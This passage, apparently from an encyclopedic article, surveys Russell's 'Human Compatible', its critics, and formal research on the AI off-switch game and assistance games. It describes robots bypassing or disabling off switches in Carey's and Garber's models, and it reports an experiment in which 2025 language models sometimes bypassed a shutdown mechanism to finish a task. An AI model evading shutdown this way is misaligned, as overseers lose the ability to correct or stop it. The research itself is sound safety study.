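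*If We Succeed* has no numbered list, but its content is the same, and Russell explains more precisely why uncertainty matters. Suppose a machine is unsure which of several objectives is the right one and will never get any more evidence. The best it can do is choose the action a with the highest average value,

Ū(a) = Σ P(θ) U(a, θ)

where θ stands for a possible set of preferences, P(θ) is its probability, and U(a, θ) is the value of the action if those are the true preferences. Ū is itself a fixed objective, so the machine behaves just like one built on the standard model. Uncertainty makes a difference only if the machine can learn more about what people want while it is running.

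Russell also became more careful about what he had proved. At TED he told the audience that "you are provably better off" with such a machine, though he called the off-switch model a very simple example and only a first step. In 2022 he wrote that, under certain assumptions about its initial beliefs, a robot solving an assistance game has "nonnegative value" to people, meaning that it will not make them worse off on average but may not help them.

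Russell also gave more attention to changing preferences. People acquire their adult preferences after birth, and these can keep changing. He asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. A machine might also gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as he thinks social media algorithms do. He leaves both problems open.

### Reviews and the argument about common sense

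Most reviewers liked *Human Compatible*. In the Guardian, Ian Sample found it convincing and called it the most important book on AI that year. In the Financial Times, Richard Waters praised its intellectual rigour and thought its dry humour kept it accessible. James McConnachie of The Times, however, found the technical parts too hard and the philosophical parts too easy. According to *Book Review* (2020), on the blog Slate Star Codex, the book mattered partly because having Russell as its author proved that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. In a Times Higher Education review, also titled *Human Compatible*, Gilbey highlighted Russell's conclusion that the remedy for human dependence on machines is probably cultural, not technical.

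The main critics rejected the premise. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in Nature that Russell had not convinced him that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. Leslie saw no intelligence in one of Russell's examples, a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) made a similar objection in a New York Times article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She argued that human intelligence is a single system whose emotions, desires and social judgement cannot easily be separated from the rest. She expected general machine intelligence to take many decades or even centuries. If a machine ever achieved it, she argued, its goals would develop along with its other abilities as it lived in human society, rather than simply being inserted, and its common sense and values would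 restrain it.

Mitchell also doubted that such a machine would keep a computer's speed and precision. She quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, just as people cannot use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. This is her weaker argument, because a thinking computer could run a calculator program.

Russell told 80,000 Hours that he used to list such objections in his talks, with his replies, but stopped when he reached about 28 because it took too long. He devoted a chapter of the book to them and adapted the chapter for IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

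In February 2021, Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated the motion that trying to build true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time", according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). In a forum post's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell said that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on a simple task would lack common sense, so it would be wrong to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that a powerful system could have harmful goals as easily as good ones, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good" as a single objective. The post concludes that by "intelligence" Russell meant the ability to influence the future in pursuit of many kinds of goal, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful.

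The disagreement is partly about words, but Mitchell was also predicting that machines able to understand what people meant would be helpful. One reader of the post replied that a machine might understand exactly what people meant and still not correct its own goals, just as a child can learn what their parents hoped they would want and go on wanting something else. Russell had made a related point to 80,000 Hours, that many machines trained by reinforcement learning contain no representation of their objective and so cannot check whether it is the wrong one.

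These replies show that intelligence does not guarantee good values, but not that a machine brought up in human society would lack them. Mitchell's suggestion that machines should acquire their goals from people is close to Russell's principle about evidence. She expects machines to do this as part of becoming intelligent, whereas he thinks engineers have to design for it. They also disagreed about what to do first. The Computing Community Consortium, a research body whose council included Mitchell, reported that she wanted attention on surveillance, bias and untrustworthy systems, while Russell wanted to rebuild the foundations of AI, not knowing "how long we have left".

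## How the essay was used and its claims tested, 2017 to 2026

The 2017 essay had much less visible influence than *Human Compatible*. Yampolskiy used it most. He sorted objections to AI risk into six categories and credited four earlier lists he had built on, including the essay's and the oldest, Alan Turing's from 1950. His long quotations from Russell, though, came from the book. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) cited the essay only once, to support the point that it is difficult to keep a machine's values aligned with its user's. Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology still used the essay as course material in 2024.

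Citation counts for the essay can be misleading because the Association for Computing Machinery lists a talk with the same title. The talk's abstract also covers racial bias, manipulation by social media and autonomous weapons. Researchers who tested Russell's idea mathematically mostly worked from the 2016 theorems and, later, from *Human Compatible*.

### A mistake in the reward function

According to the off-switch theorem, a robot that is unsure what a rational human wants benefits from letting her switch it off. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the robot's programmers have made a mistake.

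In his example, the robot can take a safe action, which is always worth 1 to the human, or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows the value of θ, but the robot considers both values equally likely. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot calculates 2 + 52θ.

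A robot with this fault values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. It is still uncertain about θ, but it learns nothing from her orders, because by its formula she should want the risky action either way. In 5 per cent of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of cases add at most 1.9 to that average, so she loses on average however well she plays.

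An off switch does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot sees no reason to stop. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot starts the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

This works only while the robot cannot avoid the switch. When Carey added a way to bypass it, the faulty robot did so, because it expected the human to sometimes press the switch by mistake. He tried two repairs. A large reward for shutting down was useless because it made even a working robot shut down. Giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have received by carrying on worked if avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off. It failed if avoiding the switch left the robot even slightly better off,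 for example because it could put the switch's parts to another use.

The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's payoff are sound but incomplete. The faulty robot has the wrong formula for that payoff, and more evidence about θ will not fix it.

Russell's side answers that the robot should have been unsure about the formula too, in line with the book's advice to rule out no possible preference. Suppose, using numbers that are not from Carey's paper, that the robot gives the minus sign a 10 per cent chance and expects the human to give a wrong order once in 200 times. If she orders the safe action, the chance of the minus sign rises to about 92 per cent, and the robot obeys.

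That rescue works only if the programmers thought of the minus sign. Two years before the book, Carey pointed out that a robot unsure about everything that might matter would have to reason about all possible worlds and all possible values, which is far beyond any computer. Programmers would have to use shortcuts, which could also contain mistakes.

Russell and three colleagues had suggested a check for errors of this kind. The robot obeys the human for a trial period while testing whether its model predicts her orders. If the model fails this test, the robot defers to her from then on. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose software treats two different actions as one. It predicts every order perfectly and passes the trial, but then always performs the worse of the two actions, so it will never shut down if shutting down was the better one.

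Carey preferred a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if much of the rest of the machine were wrong. Engineers would then have far less to get right. But the rest of the machine must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module, and neither of his repairs reliably achieved that. He thought a suitable design was feasible within the assistance-game framework but did not provide one.

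### A human who knows less than the robot

Even a faultless robot may have a good reason to bypass its off switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, showed this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) by dropping the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. That assumption is least plausible for the machines that worry Russell most, which might have more sensors than people and think much faster.

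In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Human's system | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
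| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human has to judge code she cannot see. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff is therefore 1. If the assistant instead asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, which gains 3 or loses 1, the average rises to 1.75, higher than under any other plan.

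Here the human benefits when the assistant bypasses her. She would benefit more if it could tell her which code it had, because she would then always decide correctly and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues proved that if one player can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions.

Partial remedies are less dependable. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the robot less, made the robot defer less often. Limited communication could do the same. More information or communication never lowered the players' shared payoff, so a designer who watched only the payoff could see an improvement while the human was losing control. That may not matter if the robot's objective is exactly right, but if it contains a mistake of the kind Carey described, the human has fewer chances to catch it.

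### A human who makes mistakes

The 2016 paper had already shown that a robot may stop deferring to an error-prone human, but worked out the details only for particular kinds of belief and error. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) showed that the robot's choice always depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The robot should ask rather than act when the expected harm the human would prevent exceeds the expected benefit she would block by mistake.

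Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, showed how little error may tip that balance. He used an example from Russell's book in which a robot considers booking an expensive hotel for its owner. The robot thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. With these numbers, the robot keeps asking unless it expects more than about 31 per cent of her answers to be wrong.

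Neth then made the robot more confident, with values between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the robot gains only 0.5 by asking. If it expects more than about 1.2 per cent of the answers to be wrong, it books without asking. A more confident robot tolerates less human error, and for any error rate above zero, Neth can make the robot confident enough to book without asking.

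The figure of 1.2 per cent assumes that the human is as likely to be wrong about a hotel she would hate as about one she hardly cares about. If she is noisily rational instead, most of her mistakes concern hotels that matter little to her. The same robot would then stop asking her only when her error rate reached nearly 8 per cent, according to a calculation that is not in Neth's paper. However, Neth also has in mind misheard answers, lies and self-deception, which need not become rarer as the stakes rise.

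Neth also distinguished learning the human's answer, which the robot can then ignore, from deferring, which requires the robot to abide by it. The original paper had treated the two as one. At an error rate of 2 per cent, learning the answer does the confident robot no harm, because it would book the hotel either way. Abiding by the answer would lower the average to about 39.7, so the robot has no reason to defer.

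Sometimes the robot should not obey, as with the toddler in the self-driving car. Neth accepts this, but points out that whether disobeying is sensible depends on the robot's initial beliefs. If engineers have to write down the right initial beliefs instead of the right objective, their task may still be hard.

Neth also argues that a robot might prefer not to learn at all. The rule that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes do better by avoiding evidence that could mislead them. Real machines also lack the computing power to update exactly, and an agent that knows it may update wrongly can have reason to turn down free information.

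This argument is less worrying than the one about errors. Neth shows that such an agent will refuse information in some situations, but not that those situations are common or involve off switches. Engineers could also choose not to build machines that focus on the worst case. Neth answers that many people are cautious in this way and may want machines that act the same way.

Neth concludes that attempts to prove that AI is beneficial face a dilemma. Strong assumptions allow interesting proofs, but about machines that may never exist, while weak assumptions cover more machines but allow little to be proved. He does not reject the broader idea of having machines learn what people want as they go along. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cites both *Human Compatible* and Neth's reply.

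### People who cannot choose

Russell's theory assumes that a person can rank any two futures. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examined what happens when people cannot, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their model, the human sends the robot comparisons, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these to estimate how much she likes each recipe and how uncertain that estimate is. It then decides whether to try a new recipe, leave things alone or ask her.

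They confirmed the original result for a rational human. They also found that when the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants. This supports Russell's second principle as a necessary condition, though not as a guarantee. It also counts against software that produces a single best guess with no measure of doubt.

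In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three researchers turned to options that a person cannot compare. Someone forced to choose between two such options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will interpret this as error, which gives it less reason to defer to that person. The researchers propose letting people answer that they cannot choose. Developers of language models usually do not allow this when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the model on the replies.

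The same paper proposes that an order to shut down should take strict priority over everything else the robot is doing. Ordinary utilities cannot express this priority, because a large enough gain on the task would always outweigh the order. The researchers therefore rank outcomes by obedience first, and by the task only when obedience is equal. They cite an experiment in which leading language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

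Strict priority would give the toddler in the self-driving car the final say, which is why Russell had called a similar suggestion a terrible idea. Engineers could limit the rule to authorised adults, but then they would be deciding in advance whom the machine obeys. Russell wanted obedience to follow instead from what the machine learns about people.

### More than one person

All these games have only one human, so they do not address conflicts between people. Aguirre and colleagues approached those conflicts from the consumer's side, wanting AI assistants to be loyal to their users, as doctors and lawyers are supposed to be, and not to the companies that sell the assistants. Russell's story of the assistant that delays the secretary-general's plane is an objection to this kind of loyalty. He proposes that the machine take everyone's preferences into account.

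Aguirre and colleagues replied that a truly loyal assistant would be considerate because its user is. They suggested letting users set how much weight the assistant gives to other people, above a required minimum. A more advanced assistant would learn the weight from the user's own decisions, within fixed ethical limits. They admitted that this would not stop bad people from using AI for bad ends. The proposal also requires somebody to choose the minimum, a question that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

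The mathematics of people who cannot choose between options also applies to groups. Benavoli and colleagues describe someone with several aims who rejects an option only if another is better on every aim. If each aim belongs to a different member of a family, the rule rejects a holiday only if there is another that every member prefers. It does not choose among the remaining holidays, so it leaves the family's disagreements unresolved.

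### An assistant that works

Critics could also say that assistance games were too hard to solve to be useful in practice. Earlier experiments had involved fewer than 20 possible goals. In 2025 a Berkeley group that included Russell trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, *AssistanceZero*). The game is a version of the video game Minecraft in which a human and an assistant build a house together from blocks, and only the human can see the plan. The players share a reward of +1 for each correct block they place or remove and −1 for each mistake.

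An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early moves were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and the program uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess.

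The assistant also needed a simulated human to practise with. Simulated humans that played to maximize their reward, including one that was approximately noisily rational, imitated real people poorly. After five minutes, the noisily rational one had finished 96 per cent of a house, while real people had finished 42 per cent. Assistants trained with these simulations performed worst. The best simulated human combined planning with imitation of recorded players. Much of the theory interprets human behaviour by assuming that people are noisily rational, and these results are evidence against that assumption, at least for building houses.

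Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. The results below are averages from tests with the best simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the human's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
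| Then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, without being told which helper was which. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest.

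The experiment shows that a machine can be useful while uncertain which of an enormous number of possible goals is correct, but it did not include any attempt to switch the machine off. The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because the imitation-trained assistant learned from only about nine recorded games with an expert helper. AssistanceZero also had advantages that Carey and Neth doubt a real machine would have. Its designers gave it the correct scoring rule, and it practised on houses of the same kind as those in the test.

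Companies were training their chatbots differently. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the dominant method as pretraining on large amounts of data, then imitation of good answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. RLHF resembles Russell's third principle in that its evidence comes from human choices. But it rewards the model for pleasing its raters, who can be fooled, and gives it little reason to ask what a user wants. Developers who turn the ratings into a reward function and train the model to maximize it are back to what Russell calls the standard model of AI.

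Russell and his co-authors hope to replace RLHF with an assistance game played in conversation. One language model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions. It would gain nothing by fooling the user, because the judge is given the real task, but it could still gain by fooling the judge. The simulated user would also have to behave like a real person, which was already difficult to achieve in Minecraft.
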